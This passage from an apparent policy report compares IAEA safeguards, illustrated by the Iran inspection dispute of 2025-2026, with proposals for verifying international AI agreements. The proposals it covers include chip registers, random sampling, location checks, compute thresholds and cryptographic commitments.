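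Iran objected even more strongly to Israel's role, accusing it of supplying forged documents and doubtful photographs. Israel is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Iran said that Israel had sabotaged Iranian facilities and assassinated Iranian scientists. Iran also said that the IAEA had shown it no supporting documents for several of the claims. The IAEA says it gave Iran detailed information on the reasons for its questions, which Iran denies. An outsider cannot settle this without seeing what the inspectors handed over. The particles would still be evidence even if Iran is right about every document.

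Iran blamed sabotage for the particles at Turquzabad and Varamin. It said its investigations had found no other plausible cause, and that it had shown the IAEA evidence of this on 28 May. Grossi told members in June, in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, that Iran had repeatedly given no answers or none that were technically credible, and had tried to clean up the sites. Sabotage is conceivable given Israel's record in Iran, but it is harder to test than the explanation of 2003 because there is no country to supply a matching sample, as Pakistan did then. It would also have to account for the contaminated containers that the IAEA believes Iran moved from Varamin to Turquzabad. Iran replied that moving containers is normal in a scrapyard, and that the IAEA's satellite image was poor.

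The note also described how much inspection Iran accepted. In 2024, the IAEA carried out 682 inspections in the 32 states that had safeguards agreements but no Additional Protocol in force, and 493 of those inspections were in Iran. It concluded that Iran's declared material had remained in peaceful use. This record is to Iran's credit, but the dispute was about places Iran had not declared.

On two other points, Iran and the IAEA disagreed more about the rules than the facts. Iran said nothing forbade it to enrich uranium to 60%. The IAEA accepted that enrichment under safeguards is not prohibited in itself, but said it could not ignore that Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons producing such material. They also disagreed about modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. Iran had stopped applying the rule in 2021,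 calling it a voluntary measure tied to the nuclear deal that the United States had left. The IAEA replied that Iran had accepted the rule in 2003 and could not drop it unilaterally. Iran and its supporters have also complained about leaked secrets, cameras at a workshop in Karaj, and the IAEA's use of software from the American company Palantir.

### The resolution of 12 June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board adopted a resolution that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had drafted. Nineteen members voted for it and eleven abstained. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025), and two members did not vote. The resolution has the same title as Grossi's report, and in it the IAEA Board made three findings on three legal grounds:

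| Paragraph | Finding | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Iran's many failures since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities constitute non-compliance | Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute |
| 4 | The IAEA cannot verify that there has been no diversion of nuclear material to weapons | Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement |
| 5 | The IAEA's inability to give assurance that the programme is exclusively peaceful raises questions for the Security Council | Article III.B.4 of the Statute |

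The Board left the timing of a report to the Security Council for later.

It based non-compliance on Iran's failure to cooperate, as with North Korea in 1993, and did not find that Iran was building a bomb. In *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, Alvira (2026) points out that governments have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance, so people can easily mistake such a finding for proof of a secret weapons programme.

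In its May report, in a passage that Iran's note quotes, the IAEA had found "no credible indications" that Iran was running an undeclared structured nuclear programme at the time. Days after the Israeli attack began, Grossi told CNN that the IAEA had no proof of a systematic effort to move towards a nuclear weapon. Netanyahu, by contrast, said on 13 June that Iran had recently taken steps to turn its enriched uranium into weapons. The resolution did not support that claim, though Israel may have known something the inspectors did not, because much weapons design involves no nuclear material and leaves them little to measure.

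Grossi's statement did not clear Iran either. He had told the Board the same month that Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium was of serious concern and that he could not give assurance that the country's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful. Both statements could be true whether Iran wanted a bomb or only the ability to make one.

### Whether the finding caused the attack

On 13 June, the day after the vote, Israel began bombing Iran, including several of its nuclear facilities. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Alvira cites reports that Israel timed its attack to the resolution and used it to justify war.

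The order of events is compatible with this but is weak evidence that the finding caused the attack. According to UN Geneva (2025), people were already talking about an impending Israeli attack when the Board met. Netanyahu has said he ordered preparations in November 2024, half a year before Grossi's report. Trump had given Iran sixty days to make a deal, and he remarked on 13 June that it was day 61, so his deadline expired in the same week as the vote.

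Together, this evidence makes it unlikely that Israel decided to attack because of the resolution. The resolution may have affected the date, or made the attack easier to defend abroad. To find out, a historian would need records of what Israeli ministers said to each other in early June, and would want to know whether they would have attacked if the Board had rejected the resolution.

The effect on inspections is clearer. Iran responded to the vote by announcing a new enrichment plant, and notified the IAEA of one at Isfahan the same day. Iran agreed to the inspectors' request for immediate access, but the inspectors cancelled the visit when the bombing started. Five months later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was. The finding strained relations, but inspectors still had access on 12 June and lost it because of the war.

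Seven of the facilities damaged in the attacks held nuclear material, and Iran had declared all seven to the IAEA. Intelligence agencies would have known about the large ones even without the declarations. Still, a government deciding whether to give an AI inspectorate the addresses of its data centres would probably consider that sites Iran had declared were attacked.

### Access since the attacks

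The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the attacks began, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% enriched. At 60% enrichment, 440.9 kg of uranium contains about 265 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, so Iran had enough for about ten bombs if it enriched the material further.

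Inspectors are supposed to verify such material every month, but they have not seen it since June 2025. In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the uranium at the damaged facilities, meaning the unbroken record of seals, cameras and measurements that lets inspectors rely on an earlier count. They now have to find the material and measure it again, and some of it may be under rubble. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg is still at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

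Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law on 2 July 2025. It cited safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi had told the Board on 13 June that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, which criticized the attacks without naming the attackers as offenders. The IAEA held that no domestic law could suspend the safeguards agreement, but it accepted that the damage called for new procedures.

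The two sides agreed on such procedures in Cairo on 9 September. Iran then admitted inspectors to the Bushehr power plant and several other undamaged facilities, but to none of the damaged ones. That autumn the Security Council sanctions suspended under the 2015 deal came back into force. When the Board passed another resolution in November, Iran formally cancelled the Cairo agreement (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

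A new war between the United States and Iran broke out on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities were again among the targets, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. A first round of peace talks in Pakistan failed in April. Grossi said a deal without inspectors would be "an illusion of an agreement", AP reported. On 10 June the Board noted, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, that in the past year Iran had not remedied its non-compliance (IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026)).

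About a week later the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. It allowed up to 60 days of talks on enrichment and other parts of a final deal, according to Global Issues' *US-Iran deal* (2026). Grossi said the memorandum put the IAEA in charge of supervising the nuclear part, and added, "In order to supervise, we need to inspect" (Tastan Sevinc (2026)). The inspectors' first task would be to reach the uranium, check the seals and make sure none was missing. They did not reach it because the talks stalled.

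On 9 September 2026, the day it closed the Syrian case, the Board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Iran's ambassador said the attacks had made safe access to the bombed facilities "materially impossible" (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). A foreign ministry spokesman said that Iran had committed no breach and that the American and Israeli attacks had caused what the Board called non-compliance. The attacks are a reasonable explanation for the lack of access to the bombed buildings, at least until somebody has made them safe. They do not explain why inspectors cannot visit most of the undamaged ones, and they cannot explain the finding of June 2025, which was made before the attacks began.

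President Masoud Pezeshkian said later that month that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, but the IAEA says Iran already owes it access. When the Security Council took up the matter on 27 October, Russia and China voted against putting it on the agenda but could not block it, because vetoes do not apply to procedural votes. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that Grossi told the Council his inspectors had been ready to return for many months. In mid-November he suggested that Iran take "incremental steps" towards letting them back in. Inspectors had visited Bushehr in September but had no access to any other Iranian facility.

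## The case for an inspectorate that counts chips as the IAEA counts uranium

Very few companies can make the specialised chips that train the most capable AI models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Nuclear supply is less concentrated. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) finds between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good on the international nuclear export control list, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain.

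The most direct use of the nuclear precedent would be to count chips as the IAEA counts uranium. A government that wanted a hundred thousand chips for a secret project would have to get them from one of a handful of factories, then house, power and cool them. So an inspectorate could register every chip at the factory, follow it to a data centre, and check periodically whether it was still there.

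Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA, together with an agreement that only states with regulation certified by the agency may import advanced chips. This would give states a reason to admit inspectors. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states similarly accept safeguards in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. The offer is attractive while importers have no other source of advanced chips, but it would give little incentive to a state that could make good enough chips itself.

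### What Baker takes from the nuclear record

Baker makes the historical argument. He sorts nuclear verification into three families and identifies the strongest widely used system in each: safeguards under both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, the American and Russian missile treaties that included on-site inspections, and the worldwide sensor network that monitors for nuclear tests. As of his 2023 review, none of the three had a known major failure, but their weaker predecessors did. Under comprehensive agreements alone, the IAEA missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Syria and Libya, weapons-related research in Yugoslavia, and purchases by South Korea.

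The strong systems also grew out of the weak ones. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors. During the 1960s they spread to all kinds of declared facilities, and in the 1990s to undeclared ones. Short-notice inspections are now routine, but an IAEA history that Baker quotes says governments would once have considered them "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty". The United States and the Soviet Union began with treaties that each side checked by satellite, then allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles, and later of long-range ones. Baker draws on this pattern to advise beginning early with a limited system for AI.

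The strong systems have a clean record, but Baker himself calls Additional Protocols "nearly untested" against secret weapons work, because he knows of no state that tried to build a secret plant for producing nuclear material while a Protocol applied. His one partial exception is Iran, where inspectors used the Protocol to find uranium particles at undeclared sites. That find looks less impressive now that the IAEA has dated Iran's programme to the early 2000s and before, because inspectors found most of its traces more than fifteen years late.

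The United States accused Russia of secretly developing a missile banned by treaty, about five years after the work had started. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate, because Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles five years after the accusation. The sensor network that monitors for nuclear tests detected all six of North Korea's known tests, though North Korea also announced them.

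A record of three serious attempts to cheat, all caught, would be weak evidence that a verification system is reliable. A system that catches only two cheats in three would still catch all three about 30% of the time. An observer would need to see a system catch 29 attempts in a row to be 95% confident that it catches at least nine cheats in ten.

Baker replies that the shortage of attempts to cheat is some evidence that verification works, since governments may have decided that they would be caught. That is plausible for the missile treaties, which bound both sides. It is less convincing for Additional Protocols, because a government that means to cheat can decline to sign one, and Syria never brought one into force. Baker's account of how weak systems became strong has much better support than his claim about how well the strong ones work. But in that account, the biggest improvement came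 only after Iraq had nearly built a bomb.

### Material accountancy

Uranium and plutonium are in some ways harder to count than chips. In a plant that handles nuclear material as powder or liquid, accountants compare four quantities for each period:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left, but it finds 570 kg when it takes stock. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* calls the 30 kg difference "material unaccounted for". This figure is rarely zero, because of measurement error and residue in the equipment. It can even be negative, which means the plant found more plutonium than it should have had.

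If the measurement error is 1% of the 8 tonnes that the plant handles in a year, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. The missing 30 kg would be enough for three bombs, but it would be well within the error, so inspectors would have no grounds to accuse anyone. If the 80 kg is a standard deviation and the inspectorate accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, the plant would have to lose about 260 kg before inspectors had a 95% chance of detecting it from the accounts.

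Real plants have reported gaps of this kind. In 2003 a Japanese official said that the Tokaimura reprocessing plant had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than the spent fuel was initially estimated to contain. He attributed most of the shortfall to measurement and miscalculation, Dawn reported. In 2005 the British plant at Sellafield could not account for nearly 30 kg. The UK Atomic Energy Authority called this "within international standards" and said there was no evidence of a real loss, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can't Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*. Both explanations are probably right, but no one could have confirmed them from the accounts alone.

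Critics think safeguards are weaker than the official figures suggest. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by NRDC, an American environmental group, that the IAEA should cut its significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. An error of 80 kg of plutonium would then be enough for about eighty bombs. A companion piece, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, argues that governments should forbid large plants of this type unless they have highly credible assurance against diversion.

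The IAEA supplements the material balance with cameras and seals, which cover some of the gap that stocktaking leaves. A plant that closes its books every month handles about 670 kg between stocktakings, and 1% of that is less than one significant quantity, but someone could still take a few kilograms each month. Frequent stocktaking is expensive because a large plant usually has to stop work for it, and one full check can occupy ten inspectors for up to two weeks. Baker found no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity from a plant under comprehensive safeguards, so the weakness of the accounts may have mattered less than critics feared.

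### Counting chips

An inspector at an ordinary power station has an easier job, because the uranium there is sealed into fuel assemblies with serial numbers, and the inspector can count them. Chips are items of this kind. The balance for a country's chips would be:

missing chips = registered chips + new chips − scrapped chips − chips present

Every term in a chip balance is a whole number, so nobody has to decide how large a gap measurement error could explain. If the owner is honest and the paperwork is up to date, the balance is exactly zero.

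Inspectors would not need to look at every chip either. Suppose a register lists 100,000 chips and the owner has secretly removed 1,000 of them. An inspector picks serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. Each check has a 99% chance of landing on a chip that is still there, so the chance that *n* checks in a row find nothing wrong is 0.99 to the power *n*. This falls below 5% at 299 checks. More generally, according to a formula that Baker adapts from earlier work on monitoring AI training, the number of checks needed is

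*n* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*),

where *p* is the desired probability of finding at least one gap, *M* the number of missing chips and *N* the number on the register.

The number of checks depends on the *share* of chips that is missing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If 1,000 of those were missing and inspectors sampled from the whole stock, they would need about 60,500 checks for the same 95% chance of detection. An inspectorate would therefore do better to sample each owner or data centre separately and concentrate on the places it had reason to worry about.

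Even the larger figure is within reason. Baker estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year in its stocktaking inspections, and it also verifies some 25,000 seals. It did this with about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, when estimates of the number of large data centres ranged from 100 to 1,000. His calculations are rough and the industry has grown enormously since, but they suggest that chip inspections may be affordable.

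A chip can be missing without any violation, however. In a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, technicians replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year, and if the register lagged a month behind, about 37 chips would be missing for innocent reasons at any time. A sample of 299 would include at least one of them about one time in ten. If 1,000 chips were gone, the inspector should expect about three gaps in the sample. An inspector who finds a gap should therefore count a larger sample, and make a finding only if that count confirms the shortage.

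What could somebody do with 1,000 missing chips? Assume that each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about what the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, manages at 40% of its peak rate. Assume also that they run without interruption for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a third of the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. But stolen chips can keep computing after 90 days, whereas a stolen eight kilograms of plutonium does not grow. A significant quantity of chips would therefore have to specify a period as well as a number. Reaching the European threshold would take roughly 3,200 chips for 90 days, or 800 for a year. The IAEA already sets its inspection intervals at one, three or twelve months according to how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon, and a chip inspectorate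 could do the same.

### Registers and location checks

A reliable count needs a complete register, and Baker works out what that would require. Governments would report the serial number and location of every advanced chip, and would keep these chips in factories, data centres, stores and scrapping facilities, or in transit between them. Baker also considers how someone might cheat. A factory might under-report its output, so inspectors would put meters on its machines and monitor what leaves the site. An owner might move chips out of a data centre, so inspectors would check a sample of serial numbers there. Somebody might pretend to melt down old chips, so an inspector would watch, or the owner would have to store them until they were obsolete. Baker estimates that any serious attempt to use many chips at an undeclared site would have to get past at least five layers of checks.

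Much of the recent practical work on such checks comes from American efforts to stop the smuggling of chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate methods that the US government could introduce within about a year:

| Method | Effectiveness | Maturity | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Low | Relatively established | Not invasive |
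| Inspecting the site | High | Established | Invasive |
| Inspecting by remote video | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive, during set-up only |
| Recalling random chips at short notice | High | Novel | Relatively invasive |
| Timing a chip's replies to a known server | High | Novel | Not invasive |

In a random recall, an official picks a serial number, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office. An owner who has already shipped the chip to another country will struggle to get it back in time. Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would hardly burden data centres, which replace faulty chips anyway. An international agreement would need a different destination for the chips, since a Chinese company is unlikely to send its processors to an American embassy.

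The timing method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. Advanced chips carry a secret cryptographic key that can prove their identity. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds by fibre can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Owners can make a chip seem further away by delaying its answer. They can also make it seem nearer than it is if the inspector assumes ordinary internet delays and they use a faster private line. A dense network of servers reduces both problems. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run one, plus less than $1 million to develop the chip software.

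Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing location checks of this kind. In March 2026, the Foreign Affairs Committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for exported advanced chips. However, the method cannot track a chip that is switched off, and foreign buyers may suspect that the chips transmit more than their location.

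Even the established method can fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, they prepared for an inspection by setting up non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment already sent to China. An inspector who read only the stickers would have concluded that every chip was in place. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment runs and using a powered-on chip's key to verify its identity. The 299 checks in the earlier example give 95% confidence only if each check can distinguish a real chip from a dummy.

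The "high" ratings for the two novel methods are also forecasts. Engineers have built a rough prototype of the timing check for H100 chips, but nobody has yet used it against a government trying to defeat it. The ratings come from work on export controls, where the usual opponent is a smuggler.

### Chips outside the register

An inspectorate would also have to look for undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on dangers from advanced AI, divide the task into three parts: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, making sure new chips enter the monitored stock, and finding existing chips outside it. They expect known technical measures to be enough for the first two, if necessary by switching off data centres or stopping production. They are much less confident about finding hidden chips.

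The main methods are satellite images and electricity records. A large data centre uses a lot of power day and night and must get rid of the heat this produces. The next table gives their assessment of what can be seen from outside at each size. The last column adds how much the chips could compute at the rate assumed above.

| Size, in chips equivalent to an H100 | Power | Visibility | Operations in 90 days |
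|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Difficult to conceal | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Mostly detectable by its large cooling plant, unless the owner hides it | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 3 × 10²³ |

The limit of 10,000 chips comes from one piece of open research, in which a computer program classified satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but they would also face owners trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a concealed site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that such an owner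 might build underground, pump the heat into a lake, or put the data centre inside a power station, where its power use would not stand out.

Electricity records have a similar limit. There are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in the world, few enough to investigate one by one. At 0.1 megawatts there are 10,000 to 30,000, among millions of other businesses that use as much power. Bitcoin mines can also be mistaken for data centres, because their machines run around the clock too.

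Wasil and colleagues therefore add customs data, bank records and whistleblowers. Sales records can already account for many of the chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, though it has located the data centres for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips with no known owner. That is still a very large number, although nobody suggests they are all in one place.

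If the register captures every new chip, inspectors have to account for existing chips only once, when the agreement begins. They would face the same difficulty as with North Korea's first declaration in 1992, where the dispute was about what the state had done before inspectors arrived. Time would help more with chips than it did with plutonium, because a hidden store of chips falls further behind with each new generation, while plutonium-239, the isotope most useful for bombs, has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

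### A threshold that covers less each year

The most serious weakness of chip counting is that no estimate of how many chips matter stays valid for long. The IAEA can use a fixed figure for plutonium, 8 kg, because the physics of a nuclear explosion does not change. Critics say this figure was too high from the start, but not that it should fall every year. For AI, the figure falls whenever training methods improve. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) concede this in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, although they argue for thresholds.

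Current proposals disagree about how much compute a training run may use. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four from 2025 that would ban training above a fixed limit. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, Al Ramiah and colleagues set it at 10²⁵, and the other two set it at 10²⁷. The 1,000 missing chips would reach the lowest limit in about 29 days and the highest in about 79 years. An inspectorate could therefore treat the same gap in its register as an emergency or a clerical matter, depending on which proposal the agreement followed.

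The speed of the decline is uncertain, but suppose the compute needed for some dangerous ability is 10²⁵ operations today and halves every year. A developer with 90 days would need about 3,200 chips now and about 400 in three years. If the threshold stayed at 10²⁵, the developer could then train the dangerous model legally. If governments lowered it to keep up, inspectors would have to find a site an eighth of the size. A site with 3,200 chips is already too small for the satellite method, and one with 400 would use less power than many office buildings.

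Supporters reply that governments can revise a threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel meet regularly, with the power to change the threshold quickly. They point to the EU's AI Act, under which the European Commission can update the Act's threshold without a full vote of Parliament. The panel would base changes on a broad set of tests of new models. When a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed, the panel would lower the threshold, leaving a large margin for error because such tests are still imprecise.

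This reply is good as far as the rule itself goes, and the nuclear record suggests how to write that rule. Baker notes that governments could adopt some improvements to safeguards, such as new inspection technology, by majority vote, while others needed ratification in each state. Those that needed ratification took years longer and still apply in fewer countries. A threshold fixed in the text of an AI treaty would probably be out of date before the last parliament had approved the first revision. The treaty should leave the number to a body that can change it by vote, although a government that expects to lose such votes will be reluctant to join.

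The members would also have to agree on the threshold's purpose. Belfield expected it to rise over time, so that regulators would examine only the few largest models of the day. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to keep anyone from reaching a particular level of danger, which requires the threshold to fall. A rising threshold keeps the number of inspections small, but it would exempt a cheaper copy, made next year, of a model that caused alarm this year.

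Revising the threshold does not make small sites easier to find. For those, the inspectorate would depend on its register, which in principle works as well for a chip in a cupboard as for one in a giant data centre, provided somebody recorded the chip when it left the factory. Baker's advice to start early is therefore even more important for chips than it was for uranium, because each chip sold without a record may matter more once the threshold has fallen. A lower threshold would also bring many more sites under inspection. The strictest of the four proposals would already monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which fit into two servers, and an inspectorate using that threshold would have to visit universities and medium-sized companies as well as large AI developers.

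## The case for verification that needs no trusted inspector

An inspectorate that has counted every chip in a data centre still has to find out what the chips computed. If its staff looked through the owner's files, the owner could later accuse them of misreading the files, inventing evidence, or copying the files for a rival. The IAEA has faced similar complaints. North Korea accused the secretariat of miscalculating, and Iran complained of forged documents and leaked secrets.

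Some researchers think AI verification could avoid many such disputes, because computers can produce evidence that each side checks for itself. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed design for such a system in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, for example that armies and spy agencies will use AI and that a treaty may have to cover even those uses. They call the party that must show its compliance the "prover" and the party that checks it the "verifier". In a treaty between rivals, each state would usually be both.

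### Commitments

The design depends on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters that fixes the content of a file without revealing it. People usually make one by running the file through a hash function, a formula that turns data of any length into a string of fixed length. For example, the widely used function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that gives the same string as the first.

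Suppose a developer finishes a training run in March and gives the verifier the hash of its log. In June the verifier asks to check the log. If the developer has changed a single digit since March, the log's hash will not match the one the verifier holds.

Short records need extra protection. If the log contained only a chip count between 1 and 100,000, the verifier could hash all 100,000 numbers and see which one matched. The developer therefore adds a long random number to the record before hashing and reveals both later.

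A commitment shows that the log has not changed since March, but the developer may already have been lying in March. The rest of the design mostly deals with this problem.

### From a training run to a result

Take a rule that no training run may use more than 10²⁵ operations. Harack and colleagues' design would check it roughly as follows:

1. Engineers from both sides inspect the prover's data centre and keep it under observation, so that both know what hardware it contains. They also set up a "digital perimeter", a boundary that data cannot cross without the verifier noticing.
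2. The prover trains its model. Meanwhile the hardware produces commitments to the training data, the code and the results, and sends them to the verifier. The prover keeps the files.
3. The verifier picks a sample of the commitments. The prover sends the matching files, in encrypted form, to a second data centre that both sides oversee, preferably in a neutral country.
4. Computers there hash the files and compare the results with the commitments. A match shows that these are the files from the original computation.
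5. Code that both sides have agreed on re-runs part of the training, or tests the files against the rule.
6. Both sides receive the result, and the computers delete the files.

Re-running is possible because developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. The neutral data centre can start from one saved copy, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the next copy. This also shows how much computation that stretch of training needed.

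The verifier can rely on a sample of records for the same reason it can rely on a sample of chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 randomly chosen records give a 96% chance of catching a prover that misreports one record in a thousand. If a data centre produced records at a steady rate and spent one day a year on a hidden run, about 0.27% of its records would be false. A sample of 3,200 would then almost certainly include a false record, though the re-run would still have to show that it was false.

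A prover that disliked the result would find it hard to blame the inspectors, since it had agreed to the code and supplied the data itself. The prover could also ask for a second neutral data centre to repeat the calculation. It could still refuse to hand over a file, but the verifier would hold a commitment to that file and could easily prove the refusal, much as North Korea's letters established that it had refused access.

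When checks happen after training, the prover may already have a forbidden model by the time the verifier finds out. Harack and colleagues describe a possible remedy in which the prover's hardware locks the finished model with two keys, one from each side. The verifier hands over its key only after the model passes the checks.

The design also protects secrets better than a visit does. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that people remember what they see, whereas programmers can write code that keeps and transmits nothing except the result. The 2025 report allows for a human assessor when the code cannot settle a question, who would look at the sensitive files and tell the two sides only yes or no. In the most extreme version, the assessor would then live and work in isolation for years, which would be unworkable in most cases, according to the report.

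Inspectors would still have to check the hardware at the start, return when the owner replaced parts, and make some visits at random or on request. But both sides would take part in checking the equipment, so neither would have to accept the other's word for what was in the building.

### The neutral data centre

Both sides would need to trust the second data centre with extremely sensitive material, including the prover's models and the verifier's secret tests. Nothing would normally enter or leave unless both agreed. Each side might keep the right to wipe the computers' memory on its own if it feared an attack. Building several such centres in different countries would prevent any one host from threatening to shut the system down.

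In 2025 Harack and colleagues thought construction of the centre could plausibly start immediately, but said its security problems had no publicly known robust solution. According to their report, no civilian AI data centre was believed to be able to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces. The centre would presumably attract such attacks because it would hold the secrets of two rival powers. Since it would be small and do only one job, its designers could cut it off almost completely from outside networks, but this would make it harder for the two sides to monitor the monitoring equipment.

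A mathematical alternative, the zero-knowledge proof, would avoid sending files anywhere. It lets one party prove to a verifier that a statement is true without revealing any of the data behind it. This would be close to ideal, but Harack and colleagues found that such proofs needed far too much computation for use at scale, and that it was unclear how many of a treaty's questions they could be used to answer.

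### Evidence from inside the chips

The prover's data centre has to produce commitments that the verifier can believe, and confidential computing is one way to do this. Some recent AI chips, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, can hide data and code even from the machine's owner. Such a chip uses its secret key to sign a statement of what software it is running, and a distant verifier can check the signature.

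Anyone who relies on that signature has to assume that nobody has extracted the key and that the chip has no hidden functions. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and no known technique can examine all of them without destroying the chip. If engineers took apart a few dozen chips and found nothing, that would not prove the others were the same. A Chinese verifier would therefore have to trust an American designer and a Taiwanese factory, or get access to trade secrets that neither company wants to share.

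Companies developed confidential computing for commercial customers, and Nvidia did not intend its Hopper version to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Harack thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial models and other work of low or medium sensitivity. He would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

Future chips could carry more specialised equipment, such as a meter that counts operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a proposal to scatter 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, each of which would allow only a licensed amount of computation. At 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would use about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100. That is a small share of the chip, but the circuits may take too long to deploy. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four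 years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use, a total of five and a half to eight years.

### Sealed boxes and recorded cables

The verifier can also leave the chips as they are and put trusted equipment around them. In one family of designs, a tamper-evident enclosure holds the AI chip and a simpler processor that supervises everything going in and out. The enclosure works like an IAEA seal: someone can break in but should not be able to hide it. Ansari argues that this is the right standard for a treaty, because no enclosure is likely to keep a state out altogether.

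Both sides must then assume that nobody can open and reclose the box without leaving a trace. They also have to trust the supervising processor, which would be a single point of failure. Replacing a faulty chip would require either an inspector or a new inspection afterwards. It is also unclear how much the supervision would slow the chip down.

Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid relying on a processor that both sides trust. In the design they published in June 2026, a device would sit on every cable between a group of AI computers and the outside world. It would hash the contents of all traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. It would also overwrite technical fields where the prover could hide messages, and release the data on a fixed schedule so that the timing carries as little information as possible.

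Each side supplies some of the parts and distrusts the rest, so passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light in two, give each side a copy of the signals it needs to check the other's parts. The prover can recompute the hashes to confirm that the verifier receives only the hashes, and the verifier can check that the prover has not altered them.

The device also needs random numbers that neither side can control, and it uses commitments to get them. Each side chooses a number and commits to it, and they reveal their numbers only after both have committed. The device then produces a number that has a 1 wherever the two differ, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to choose before seeing the other's number.

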